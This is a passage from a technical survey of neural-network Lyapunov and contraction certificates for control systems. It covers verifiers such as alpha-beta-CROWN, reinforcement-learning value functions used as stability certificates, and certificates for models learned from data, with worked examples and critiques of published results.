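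In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) also used a mixed-integer solver. Their largest system was a planar vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables. They meant to check every state whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, lies between 0.1 and 1. Yang and colleagues found that the released code used the smallest coordinate instead, so it checked only states where all six coordinates were at least 0.1 in absolute value. Of the box where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, this left 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, unchecked instead of the intended millionth, and every path to the origin passes through the unchecked region. Wu's group corrected the code in December 2023, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to finish training on this aircraft.

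### Certifying up to the walls of the box

Most verifiers check inequalities over a box, while a certified region is usually a sublevel set of V. Earlier methods therefore proved that V decreases throughout a box and then took the largest sublevel set inside it. This failed during training on the quadrotor, because a search always found states in the box where V did not decrease. For example, when the craft is at the right-hand wall of the box and moving outward at 4 metres per second, its next state lies outside the box whatever the rotors do.

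Yang and colleagues ask for a decrease only where it is needed. Let B be the box, x⁺ = F(x) the closed loop, ρ a positive number and κ a fraction between 0 and 1. At every state x in B, at least one of two things must hold:

- V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and F(x) is in B;
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

The certified region S consists of the states x in B with V(x) < ρ. The second alternative fails at every state in S, so the first holds, which means that the next state is in B and its V is at most (1 − κ)V(x). This bound is below ρ, so the next state is also in S. By induction, a path that starts at x₀ in S has V ≤ (1 − κ)^t V(x₀) after t steps, so V goes to zero. By the same argument as in continuous time, the state then converges to the origin, and paths that start near the origin stay near it.

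The simplest example is a point in the plane with x⁺ = x + 0.1u, the policy u = −x and V = |x|². Each step multiplies the state by 0.9 and V by 0.81. On the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, V falls by more than a tenth and the next state stays in the square. With ρ above 2, the new condition certifies the whole square, while the older method certifies only the inscribed disc, which is 79% of the area. The loss grows with dimension, since the inscribed ball fills 8% of a six-dimensional cube and 1.6% of an eight-dimensional one.

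*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network verifier α,β-CROWN, gives a continuous-time version in which the region may touch a wall of the box wherever the velocity does not point outward. For the damped spring, the largest sublevel set inside the square covered 59% of it. The continuous-time version certifies the whole part of the square with V < 3/2, which by a direct calculation covers about 87%. On the top wall the vertical velocity is −x₁ − 1, which points inward, and on the right-hand wall the horizontal velocity is x₂, which points inward wherever x₂ is negative. The part with V < 3/2 is certified because it meets the walls only at such points and their mirror images.

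### Counterexamples from gradient ascent

The learner–falsifier loop in the pendulum section called a slow solver in every round. Yang and colleagues instead search for counterexamples by gradient ascent. They define the violation at a state as the smaller of how badly the state fails the decrease-and-stay condition and how far V lies below ρ. The program starts from many random states, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and returns it to the box whenever it steps outside. It adds the states it finds to the training set, and the learner adjusts the controller, V and, in the lidar version, the observer.

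Yang and colleagues add two more terms to the loss. The first penalises values of V above ρ at states they want S to contain, because training could otherwise satisfy the condition by shrinking S to almost nothing. The second penalises large weights, which make the later proof harder. For both quadrotors, V is a quadratic function that is positive by construction, and the controller has two hidden layers of eight units.

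Gradient ascent can miss a counterexample, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the condition holds. After training, α,β-CROWN checks the condition rigorously, and bisection finds the largest ρ that passes. The check took 1.1 hours for the quadrotor with full state and 8.9 hours for the one with lidar. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) later ran the same code and reported in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that training took only about eight minutes in each case.

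### Bounding a network with straight lines

The method inside α,β-CROWN is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let x⁺ = x + 0.1u, with the policy u = −x written as a ReLU network,

u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x).

Suppose the program has to prove that x⁺ ≤ 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Plain interval arithmetic bounds x by 1 and 0.1u by 0.1, and adding them gives 1.1. The proof fails because the calculation ignores how u depends on x.

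Linear bound propagation keeps that connection. When s ranges from −1 to 1, the function max(0, s) lies below the line (s + 1)/2 and above the line αs, for any slope α between 0 and 1. To bound x⁺ from above, the program uses the upper line for the unit with a positive weight and the lower line for the unit with a negative weight:

x⁺ ≤ x + 0.1((1 − x)/2 − αx) = 0.05 + (0.95 − 0.1α)x.

With α = 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.9, which is the true maximum. The "α" in the verifier's name refers to adjusting such slopes. In larger networks, the program works backward from the output and replaces each nonlinear operation, including sines and products, with a pair of linear bounds. The result is a linear function of the state, whose extreme value over a box lies at a corner. Li and colleagues say this takes about as much computation as a gradient.

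If the bound is too loose, the program splits the box and recomputes the bound on each part, a method called branch-and-bound. In the example, splitting at x = 0 makes the bound exact, because each ReLU unit is then either on or off throughout each half. A part passes once the bounds prove that V ≥ ρ throughout it or that the decrease-and-stay condition holds throughout it. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of parts at once.

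Splitting does not solve the problem at the origin. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, the program has to prove that 0.81x² − 0.9x² ≤ 0. Suppose it bounds the two squares separately on the interval from 0 to h. The lowest possible upper line for x² is hx, and the best lower lines are tangents 2cx − c². The combined bound is

0.81hx − 0.9(2cx − c²).

This is positive at x = 0 unless c = 0, in which case it is positive at x = h. The same happens for every h, however small, because the margin and the error shrink together.

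A small tolerance avoids the impasse but weakens the theorem. One sample program in the tutorial, also with κ = 0.1, accepts any state where V misses the required decrease by less than 10⁻⁶. Applying V⁺ ≤ 0.9V + 10⁻⁶ repeatedly proves only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵. For V = |x|², the state is then within about 0.003 of the origin. Proving convergence to the origin itself requires a separate argument, such as the linearization used for the pendulum.

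### Training on boxes

Two networks can agree at every state and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In the one-dimensional example, add two more units that both compute max(0, x), and give them the output weights 100 and −100. Their contributions cancel, so the policy does not change. But the verifier relaxes each unit separately, and its best upper bound on x⁺ over the whole interval rises from 0.9 to 5.05. A loss that measures violations at individual states is the same for both networks. (This example is a direct calculation.)

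Shi and colleagues therefore train on boxes instead of points. They divide the region of interest into boxes and compute the verifier's upper bound on the violation over each one. The bound is differentiable in the network's weights, so gradient descent can lower it directly. After each pass through the data, the program splits every box whose bound is still positive, along the coordinate that reduces the loss most, so the boxes become small only in the hard parts of the region. The loss also includes a lightly weighted term from a search for counterexamples, and another that penalises V at random states whenever too few of them lie in S.

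For the lidar quadrotor, training started with 44,032 boxes and ended with 20 million. The bounds proved the condition on 94% of them without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then started from these boxes and completed the proof.

| Plant | State variables | Proof time, Yang and colleagues | Volume of region | Proof time, Shi and colleagues | Volume of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
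| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

On the lidar quadrotor, the proof was 11 times faster and the region 164 times larger. The speedup depends on reusing the training boxes; without them, the check had not finished after 12 hours. Training took two hours instead of eight minutes, but the total time still fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8. On the quadrotor with full state, the total rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51. Shi and colleagues also certified a controller, in 16 seconds, for the vertical take-off aircraft on which the corrected code from Wu's group had failed.

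Volume in eight dimensions grows with the eighth power of width, so making a region only 1.9 times as wide in every direction makes it about 164 times as large. The new region fills about 0.1% of the box, while the largest ellipsoid that fits in the box with its axes along the coordinates would fill 1.6%. An ellipsoid of the same shape would reach 38% of the way to the walls if it had the volume of Yang and colleagues' region, and 72% if it had the volume of the new region.

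### Where scale stands

Eight dimensions are still hard because the verifier has to check so many boxes. α,β-CROWN visited 154 million boxes for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the lidar version, which corresponds to about 15 divisions per coordinate. With as many divisions, a quadrotor with twelve state variables would need about 10¹⁴ boxes, or more than four years at the speed of the lidar proof. This extrapolation is rough because the program splits unevenly and better training reduces the need for splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the networks' internal units as well as on the state.

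Large networks are less of an obstacle to verification than large input regions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest of seven verifiers, which α,β-CROWN won. The benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters and a Lyapunov problem for the planar quadrotor with only 275 parameters. The image problems involve checking whether small changes to a given picture can alter its classification, while the Lyapunov problem covers a whole range of positions, tilts and speeds. Its designers replaced the plant's equations with a small ReLU network so that more tools could handle it, but only two of the seven teams listed it among the benchmarks they entered.

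The α,β-CROWN team reported in the competition that a new way of discarding parts of boxes had cut the running time on Lyapunov problems by more than half. Gains of that size help with a fixed plant but do little to raise the dimension that can be handled. If each coordinate needs 15 divisions, adding one coordinate multiplies the work by 15, and it takes about four halvings to offset that.

Uncertainty adds dimensions too. To allow for wind, say, the tutorial treats the disturbance w as an extra input to the verifier and asks that

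V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) never exceeds some number ν. If ν ≤ κρ, then V cannot rise above ρ, so the state stays in the region, provided that each step also stays in the box. Each component of the disturbance is one more coordinate to split.

### Certificates that compare two paths

A different kind of certificate proves that paths approach each other. Let J be the Jacobian of the closed loop x' = F(x), the matrix of its partial derivatives. The loop is contracting on a region if there are a number c > 0 and a positive definite matrix M(x) for which

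MJ + JᵀM + M' + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue at any state of the region. Here M' is the rate at which M changes along the path. M defines a way of measuring distance, and the distance between two paths then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), as long as the paths and a shortest route between them stay inside the region.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a matrix M for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under ten minutes. They certified the region as a single box. Bound propagation gives an interval for each of the 100 entries of a matrix, and the program has to bound the largest eigenvalue over all matrices within those intervals. Trying both ends of every interval would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, but a known theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

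One box can suffice partly because the contraction condition can hold strictly at the target, where the decrease of a Lyapunov function goes to zero. For x' = −x with M = 1, the expression above equals 2c − 2 at every state, including the origin, so it is negative whenever c < 1. The result also depends on how the program writes the condition. Harapanahalli and colleagues compare two algebraically equal forms on the same intervals. Bound propagation places one between −5.75 and 1.5, which is inconclusive, and the other between −5 and 0, which proves contraction.

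Contraction alone does not keep the state in the region. The loop x' = 5 − x is contracting on the interval from −1 to 1, but every path that starts there leaves the interval on its way to 5. But if the origin is an equilibrium and M is constant, xᵀMx is a Lyapunov function, and any of its sublevel sets inside the box is a certified region.

The condition is also stricter than stability. The loop x' = −x³ converges to the origin from every state but is not contracting near it, because convergence there is slower than exponential. However, a contracting controller can follow moving targets, which a Lyapunov function for hover does not guarantee. If the craft can fly a path x̄(t) with inputs ū(t), then under an extra condition on M, the policy u = k(x) − k(x̄) + ū makes the craft converge to that path, as long as the paths stay in the region.

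### What can make a proof unsound

A branch-and-bound proof is a very long calculation, and one error can invalidate it. The lidar proof involved 2.7 billion boxes. If the computed bound for one of them is on the correct side of zero by less than the accumulated rounding error, V may fail to decrease somewhere in that box. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, describe its bounds as sound even in floating-point arithmetic.

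Rounding affects the controller as well as the verifier. Yang and colleagues make the thrust exactly right at hover by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output at the current state. In 32-bit arithmetic, if both outputs are close to 1, their difference can be wrong by about 10⁻⁷, however near the craft is to hover. A proof of convergence to the origin over the real numbers therefore holds for the running program only down to errors of roughly that size.

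Software faults are harder to estimate. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the organisers check the reported counterexample by running the network on it. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof is accepted as correct. Two benchmarks address this problem. Every property in SoundnessBench is false, so any reported proof points to a bug, and some of the counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. SAT ReLU encodes logic formulas with known answers as networks. Either benchmark can expose a faulty verifier, but passing both does not show that a verifier is correct on a quadrotor.

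A verifier cannot detect that its user has specified the wrong states to check, as happened with the vertical take-off aircraft. Published descriptions are not always precise enough to prevent such mistakes. For the lidar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues describe six rays, while Shi and colleagues, who follow the same setup, report four. For the planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues give a tilt limit of π/2 for the box, while Shi and colleagues give π. Readers therefore have to check the code to learn exactly which plant and states a proof covers.

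## Swing-up policies from reinforcement learning: turning a value function into a certificate

A motor that is too weak to lift a hanging rod directly can still bring it upright by swinging it back and forth until it has enough speed. Reinforcement learning can find such swing-up policies by trial and error. A program runs a policy in a simulator, charges a cost ℓ(x, u) at every step, and adjusts the policy to lower the total. The cost might be the squared distance from the target plus a charge for the input. A cost k steps ahead usually counts with weight γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function

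V_γ(x₀) = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γℓ(x₁, u₁) + γ²ℓ(x₂, u₂) + …,

which is the total discounted cost of following the policy from x₀.

A policy trained this way comes without a certificate. Its value function is a natural candidate for one, because the proof of Sontag's theorem also builds V as a total cost, though without a discount.

### What discounting does to the argument

Without a discount, V(x) = ℓ(x, u) + V(x⁺). V therefore falls at each step by exactly the cost just paid, which is positive away from the origin. With a discount, V_γ(x) = ℓ(x, u) + γV_γ(x⁺), and rearranging gives

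V_γ(x⁺) − V_γ(x) = [(1 − γ)V_γ(x) − ℓ(x, u)]/γ.

The value function falls only where ℓ(x, u) > (1 − γ)V_γ(x). The right-hand side is a weighted average of the present cost and all later ones, since the weights (1 − γ)γ^k add to 1. A swing-up can violate this condition because a rod that has swung partway up one side may have to fall back through the bottom, which makes the costs just ahead higher than the present one. If γ is small, the low costs of the long rest upright afterwards get little weight in the average.

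Discounting can also make the best policy unstable. Take the plant x⁺ = 2x + u with the cost x² + u². The optimal value function has the form px², where p is the positive solution of

γp² + (1 − 5γ)p − 1 = 0,

and the optimal policy turns the plant into x⁺ = 2x/(1 + γp).

| γ | p | Optimal input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.24 | −0.62x | 1.38x |
| 1/3 | 3 | −x | x |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | −1.28x | 0.72x |
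| 0.9 | 4.16 | −1.58x | 0.42x |
| 1 | 4.24 | −1.62x | 0.38x |

The state converges only if γp > 1, which means γ > 1/3. At γ = 0.2 the state grows by 38% per step, yet the total cost is finite because each step's discounted cost is only 0.2 × 1.38² = 0.38 times the one before. The state diverges under the optimal policy because a larger control input would add more to the current cost than it would save in discounted future cost.

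Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, studied nonlinear plants under assumptions on controllability and on detectability through the cost. They proved that, for any bounded set of starting states and any neighbourhood of the target, the optimal inputs bring the state from that set into that neighbourhood if γ is close enough to 1. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, gave sufficient conditions for convergence to the target itself.

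How close to 1 is close enough? For linear plants, Postoyan and colleagues have a test that adds a quadratic term to V_γ and asks for a decrease at every step. On x⁺ = 2x + u it proves stability only for γ > 0.809. The gap comes from the estimates in the test. In this example the best added term is vanishingly small, and the test then amounts to replacing ℓ/γ by x² and V_γ by the larger undiscounted cost (2 + √5)x². This gives

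V_γ(x⁺) − V_γ(x) ≤ −x² + (2 + √5)x²(1 − γ)/γ,

which is negative only for γ > 0.809. V_γ itself falls for every γ > 1/3, as any multiple of x² does when the state shrinks at each step.

With more state variables, the value function may not be a Lyapunov function for the loop even when the loop is stable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables in which the loop is stable for every γ above 0.12, but V_γ decreases at every state only when γ is about 0.97 or more. The value function is always a Lyapunov function for a different system, x⁺ = √γ(A + BK)x, in which each next state is √γ times that of the real loop, x⁺ = (A + BK)x.

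Raising γ can destabilize the loop. The plant in this example converges without control, and for γ below 0.02 the optimal policy barely affects it. Between 0.02 and 0.12, the policy destabilizes it. de Brusse and colleagues prove that the loop is stable exactly when adding some quadratic function to γV_γ yields a Lyapunov function. The added function may be negative at some states, which earlier tests did not allow. Their simpler sufficient test proves stability from γ = 0.30 upward in their example. For x⁺ = 2x + u, a direct calculation shows that the simpler test gives the exact threshold of 1/3.

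### A decrease on average over several steps

Another way to repair the value function is to ask less of it. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use a condition that Annika Fürnsinn and colleagues introduced in 2023 for predictive control. Let x₁, …, x_M be the next M states of the closed loop from x. A continuous function V, zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, is a generalized Lyapunov function if there are weights σᵢ(x) ≥ 0, averaging at least 1, such that

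(1/M)[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

at every x other than the origin. With M = 1 this is essentially the usual condition. With a larger M, V may rise for a few steps if it falls enough afterwards.

For example, the point mass pushed at fixed intervals satisfies the condition everywhere under the two-step policy. Its squared distance from the origin can rise in the first step, but by at most a factor of 4, and it is zero after the second. With M = 2 and the weights 0.4 and 1.6, the average is therefore at most 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times the starting value.

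To see why the condition forces convergence, suppose the weighted average is at most (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ > 0. Then at least one of the next M values of V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), since otherwise their weighted average would exceed that bound. Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of states along the path at which V shrinks at least geometrically. From each such state x, the next M values also satisfy V(xᵢ) ≤ M(1 − κ)V(x)/σᵢ, so if the weights have a positive lower bound, V goes to zero along the whole path.

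A path can temporarily leave a sublevel set. For example, the point mass starts inside the unit disc at (1, 0), moves outside it to (1, −1), and then reaches the origin. The set V ≤ ρ is still part of the region of attraction if the condition holds throughout it, because every path returns to it within M steps. However, the excursion matters for a machine that must not cross some boundary. With the weights 0.4 and 1.6, V can reach almost 5ρ during the excursion.

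For constant weights that average exactly 1, the multi-step condition is an ordinary Lyapunov condition for another function. With M = 2, this function is

W(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(x₁),

and its change over one step is exactly the weighted average minus V(x). For the point mass with all the weight on the second step, W is 3x² + 4xv + 3v², the function that Massera's sum produced. Long and colleagues print a different formula, V(x) + βV(x₁), where β would have to be below 0.2 for the point mass with weights 0.4 and 1.6. That function rises from at most 1.4 to 2 in the first step from (1, 0), so it is not a Lyapunov function. The correct W shows where the extra power comes from: it contains a simulated step of the closed loop, so a small network V can represent a more complicated certificate.

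Long and colleagues also apply the idea to x⁺ = 2x + u. They report that a two-step test with the weights 1.54 and 0.46 lowers the bound from 0.809 to 0.623, and that longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. The theorem behind these figures cannot be correct as printed. For this plant, its conditions also hold with the weights 0.2 and 1.8, which would imply stability for every γ above 0.09, but the state diverges for every γ below 1/3. (In the theorem's notation, one choice is ϖ = 1, S₀ = 0.1, S₁ = 0.5 and S₂ = 100.) The loop is stable above 0.623, but this proof does not establish it. A multi-step condition cannot help on this plant, because the state changes by the same factor at every step, so V = px² falls over two steps only if it falls in one.

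### Trained policies, tested at sampled states

For nonlinear plants, Long and colleagues start from the critic J of a finished policy and train a correction network N:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |N(x) − N(0)| + 0.01|x|².

Another network outputs the weights σᵢ at each state. The training loss penalises states where the weighted average exceeds 0.98V(x). The policy does not change.

The pendulum is a uniform rod with a torque limit of mgl/5, which can hold it at rest only up to a tilt of 23.6 degrees, so the policy has to swing it up. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for each of three policies, trained with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. For a cart that swings up a pole, with M = 20, it held at all 1,000,000 sampled states for a SAC and a TD-MPC policy. The PPO policy failed to stabilize the cart-pole from some starting states. The tests excluded a ball around the origin, of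 radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole, because trained policies often settle near the target instead of at it.

These tests don't prove that the condition holds everywhere. If it failed on 0.03% of the pendulum's states, 10,000 independent samples would still miss the failures about one time in twenty. The pendulum's state space has an area of about 100, so the failures could fill a disc of radius 0.1, twice the radius of the excluded ball. Paths can also pass through such a disc far more often than random samples hit it.

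For a continuous policy, the pendulum condition has to fail somewhere. The starts with the rod at rest, one for each tilt, form a closed loop that winds once around the circle of angles. The simulator moves and stretches this loop at each step, but under a continuous policy the loop stays closed and keeps winding around the circle. If every start converged to the upright position, the whole loop would eventually fit into a small ball there, where it could not wind around the circle. So from some start the rod never settles upright. But if the condition held at every state outside the excluded ball, and the policy kept the rod upright from inside it, the rod would settle upright from every start.

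The argument applies to policies trained with PPO and SAC because they are continuous networks and, in this simulator, take the sine and cosine of the tilt as inputs. The starting states from which such a policy fails probably form a thin set, such as the boundary between states where it swings left first and states where it swings right first. Random samples would rarely land close enough to this set to reveal a failure.

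### Controllers trained with a certificate, and proved

In separate experiments, Long and colleagues trained the controller and V together, as Yang and colleagues did, and used α,β-CROWN to prove the condition. Their condition matches Yang and colleagues', except that the weighted average replaces V at the next state, and the next M states must all stay in the box. They chose constant weights by grid search, because verifying a network that sets the weights is still too hard. The table gives the volume of the certified region, with its share of the box in brackets.

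| Plant | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 (7%) | 76.7 (13%) | 89.6 (16%) |
| Path tracking | 21.8 (61%) | 23.4 (65%) | 23.9 (66%) |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 (3.8%) | 109.5 (4.0%) | 113.5 (4.2%) |

The pendulum's region more than doubled. The quadrotor's grew by 10%, which in six dimensions makes it only 1.6% wider in each direction. Verification took longer for larger M because the verifier has to bound M successive states, each requiring another pass through the plant and the controller.

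Unlike the pendulum in the swing-up test, this one has the strong motor of the earlier certified pendulums, which can lift the rod directly from any tilt. The verified result therefore does not cover any policy that has to swing the rod up. A better form of V can also help more than a longer horizon. With the same torque limit and range of angles, the PLNet of Ledesma Martin and Pauli reached an average area of 132 with a one-step condition.

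### Learning the undiscounted cost of a finished policy

The discount belongs to the training of the policy, and a certificate need not keep it. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, take a finished policy and train a new network to satisfy the undiscounted equation

V(x) = ℓ(x)² + V(x⁺),

where ℓ(x) is now the distance from the goal. If the policy converges exponentially near the goal, the exact solution is finite precisely on the region of attraction. Each training example is a single step of the closed loop, so the program doesn't need long simulations.

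The policies turn or move a rigid body to a target orientation or pose, in the plane or in space, so the state has between one and six variables. The input directly sets how far the body turns and moves in each step, so there is no momentum to control. Tariq and colleagues first subtract the network's output at the goal, which makes the goal an exact equilibrium. They then estimate the linearised loop at the goal and use it to compute a quadratic function, which V follows near the goal. Of 48 policies, trained with four algorithms, 39 passed the stability check. The nine failures included all six SAC and TD3 policies for poses in space. Those policies settled near the goal without reaching it, and after the subtraction the goal was an unstable equilibrium.

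A certificate was easy to find for 31 of the 39 policies, where the learned V and two quadratic functions all gave the whole ball of states under study. For the other eight, the learned V gave a larger region than both quadratic functions, and in six of these the difference was more than one percentage point of the starting states.

The differences were larger when Tariq and colleagues changed the actuators, for example by rotating the direction in which the body moves by up to 40 degrees. They screened 300 such loops and evaluated the 55 on which quadratic functions fell well short, so the results describe hard cases rather than typical ones. On these, the relearned V recovered a median of 99.9% of the region found by long simulations, compared with 59% for each quadratic function. In 21 of the 32 loops with rotated actuators, the old certificate's region no longer met the Lyapunov conditions,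 although every sampled start in it still converged under the policy.

Tariq and colleagues gave formal proofs, by interval arithmetic, only for the 11 loops for rotation in the plane, which have one state variable. For the rest, they relied on samples and on searches for counterexamples. Their theorem guarantees a valid region if V is within 0.005 of the exact cost throughout a region where that cost can reach 265. They know of no trained network that meets this requirement. Training took 2.5 to 6.7 hours per loop with changed actuators, while estimating the region from long simulations took less than an hour. The advantage of V is that its conditions involve only one step, so they are easier to prove than a statement about whole paths.

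### Critics that change or choose the input

Several recent methods build the Lyapunov condition into reinforcement learning itself. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) learns a Lyapunov function from stored data alongside SAC and PPO policies, and reports better performance on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. *MSACL* (2025) trains a Lyapunov function on multi-step sequences and reports better performance on six simulated benchmarks.

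Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, keeps adjusting the critic while the plant runs. If the critic V(x, θ) has parameters θ, the chain rule gives

V' = ∇ₓV·x' + ∇_θV·θ'.

The program can change θ to make V fall even when the motion of the state would make V rise, so a falling V doesn't by itself show that the state is approaching the target. If V = θx², for example, x could double while θ shrinks to an eighth of its value, and V would halve even though the state had moved away. Osinenko therefore keeps θ in a bounded set and requires V to stay above a fixed positive function of the distance from the target, whatever θ is. If the program can always find a permitted change of θ that makes V fall fast enough, the state converges to the target.

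Such a change does not always exist. In Osinenko's example, the system is x' = x + u, the critic is V = θx² with θ between 0.1 and 1, and the policy is u = −2θx. With θ fixed at 0.75, the closed loop is x' = −0.5x and V falls. At θ = 0.1, the closed loop is x' = 0.8x and V rises at the rate 0.16x². Since θ is already at its minimum, lowering it cannot offset the rise. So the program can get stuck at a bad critic even when the set of critics contains a good one.

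With a critic of 101 adjustable parameters, the method passed its checks from all 600 sampled starts on a cart-pole with a force limit of 12 newtons. The proved certificate covers only a neighbourhood of the upright position. The cart-pole model has no friction, no sensor noise and no limit on the length of the track. The method used less computing time than predictive control, but the pole took longer to settle and the cart travelled farther.

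Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, leave the learned policy and its critic fixed and add a fallback controller already proven to reach a goal region and stay there. At each step, a rule based on the critic's estimate and a random number decides whether the policy or the fallback sets the input. They prove that, under their assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal region and stays there, and they bound the probability that it takes long or strays far. In four simulated tasks, it reached the goal in every observed run. Because the guarantee comes from the fallback controller, the learned policy doesn't need a certificate and the critic doesn't have to be a Lyapunov function, but an engineer must already have a proven controller for the plant.

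## A system known only from data: what a certificate for a learned model proves

The theorems and verifiers described so far assume that f is known. For many machines, engineers have no exact equations, only recordings of states, inputs and the resulting motion. They can fit a model to the recordings and use a verifier to obtain a certificate, but the resulting proof is about the model. It extends to the machine only if the model's error is small compared with the rate at which V falls.

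### A margin for model error

Let F be the real closed loop and F̂ the fitted one, and suppose that they differ by at most ε at every state of a region. Suppose also that V falls at a rate of at least m(x) under the fitted model, and that the gradient of V has length at most G(x). On the real plant,

V' = ∇V·F̂ + ∇V·(F − F̂) ≤ −m(x) + εG(x),

so V falls wherever m(x) > εG(x).

For V = |x|², the fitted loop F̂(x) = −x and ε = 0.01, we get m = 2|x|² and G = 2|x|, so the condition becomes |x| > 0.01. The certificate proves that every path converges to the region |x| ≤ 0.01, since |x(t)| ≤ 0.01 + |x(0)|e^(−t). These assumptions can't guarantee a smaller radius, because the real loop could be x' = −x + 0.01, which settles at 0.01.

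Even if the real loop has an equilibrium at the origin, its state may not converge there. The loop x' = −x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has such an equilibrium and differs from the fitted loop by at most 0.01, but near zero it behaves like x' = 9x. The state moves away from the origin and settles at about 0.0029 on one side or the other. To prove convergence, we also need a bound on the slope of the error. If the error is zero at the origin and its slope is at most L, then the error at x is at most L|x|, and V' ≤ −2(1 − L)|x|². With L below 1, every path converges to the origin.

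Certificates that compare two paths need the slope everywhere. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) gives the condition for carrying a contraction certificate over to the real plant. Suppose that the fitted model satisfies the contraction inequality with a margin η, that the velocities are wrong by at most δ₀, and that the Jacobian is wrong by at most δ₁. The certificate carries over if

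η > μδ₀ + 2bδ₁,

where b bounds the size of the matrix M and μ bounds how fast M varies with the state. A Lipschitz bound on the fitted model does not limit δ₁. That takes information about the real plant, such as a bound on its own Jacobian.

For barrier functions, model error enlarges the set in which the real system is guaranteed to stay. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) considers a barrier function φ, whose safe set is φ ≥ 0, and a policy that guarantees φ' ≥ −αφ on a learned model. If the model error is at most γ and the gradient of φ is at most L, paths of the real system that start in the safe set can leave it, but φ cannot fall below −Lγ/α.

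### A bound from densely spaced samples

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues describe the stability analysis in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) as the first for learning the model, the controller and V together. One network learns f from samples of states and inputs. A second network supplies V and the controller, and dReal checks the result.

Their error bound compares each state-input pair with the nearest sample. Let δ be the largest distance to that sample, s the largest error at any sample, and K and K̂ the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the fitted network. Between the pair and the sample, f changes by at most Kδ and the network by at most K̂δ, so

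ε = (K + K̂)δ + s.

If the gradient of V never exceeds M, dReal only has to prove that V falls at some rate β > Mε under the fitted model.

| | Unicycle following a circle | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K (plant) | 45 | 33.2 |
| K̂ (network) | 108 | 634 |
| Sample distance δ | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Error at samples s | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Resulting ε | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| Largest ε allowed, β/M | 0.0226 | 0.0392 |

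Both plants pass by a margin of about 2% or less, but the samples must be extremely close together. For the unicycle, the states fill a disc of radius 0.8 and the inputs run from −5 to 5. Covering that set with balls of radius 0.0001 takes at least 5 × 10¹² samples. Zhou and colleagues sampled the whole range of inputs, although the bound is needed only at the inputs that the policy chooses, which would take far fewer samples. They give no sample count for this example, but they used 9 million for a Van der Pol oscillator without an input.

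More data cannot determine K, because the slope between two samples gives only a lower bound, and the plant may change more steeply between them. Zhou and colleagues assume that K is known, and in their experiments they calculated it from the equations.

Using single numbers for β and M also leaves a larger region without a proof. In the example with V = |x|² on the unit ball, M is 2 and the required rate of decrease is 0.02, which V reaches only where |x| > 0.1. This makes the region ten times as wide as with the local gradient. The solver also skips a ball around the origin, as in the earlier pendulum proofs. For this pendulum, the ball has a radius of at least 0.4, or 23 degrees of tilt.

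To fill the gap, Zhou and colleagues assume that the plant's linearization at the origin is known and that a quadratic function derived from it proves convergence from the whole ball. They do not check this for their trained controllers. The unicycle shows why such a check matters. Its printed controller sets the turning rate to

5 tanh(−5.955d − 4.034θ + 0.1974),

where d is the distance from the path and θ the heading error. At unit speed (the paper does not state the speed), following a unit circle requires a turning rate of 1, but the formula gives 0.974 when d and θ are zero. By a direct calculation, the vehicle settles about 0.0009 from the path. An error of that size hardly matters in practice, but a certificate of convergence to the path would be false.

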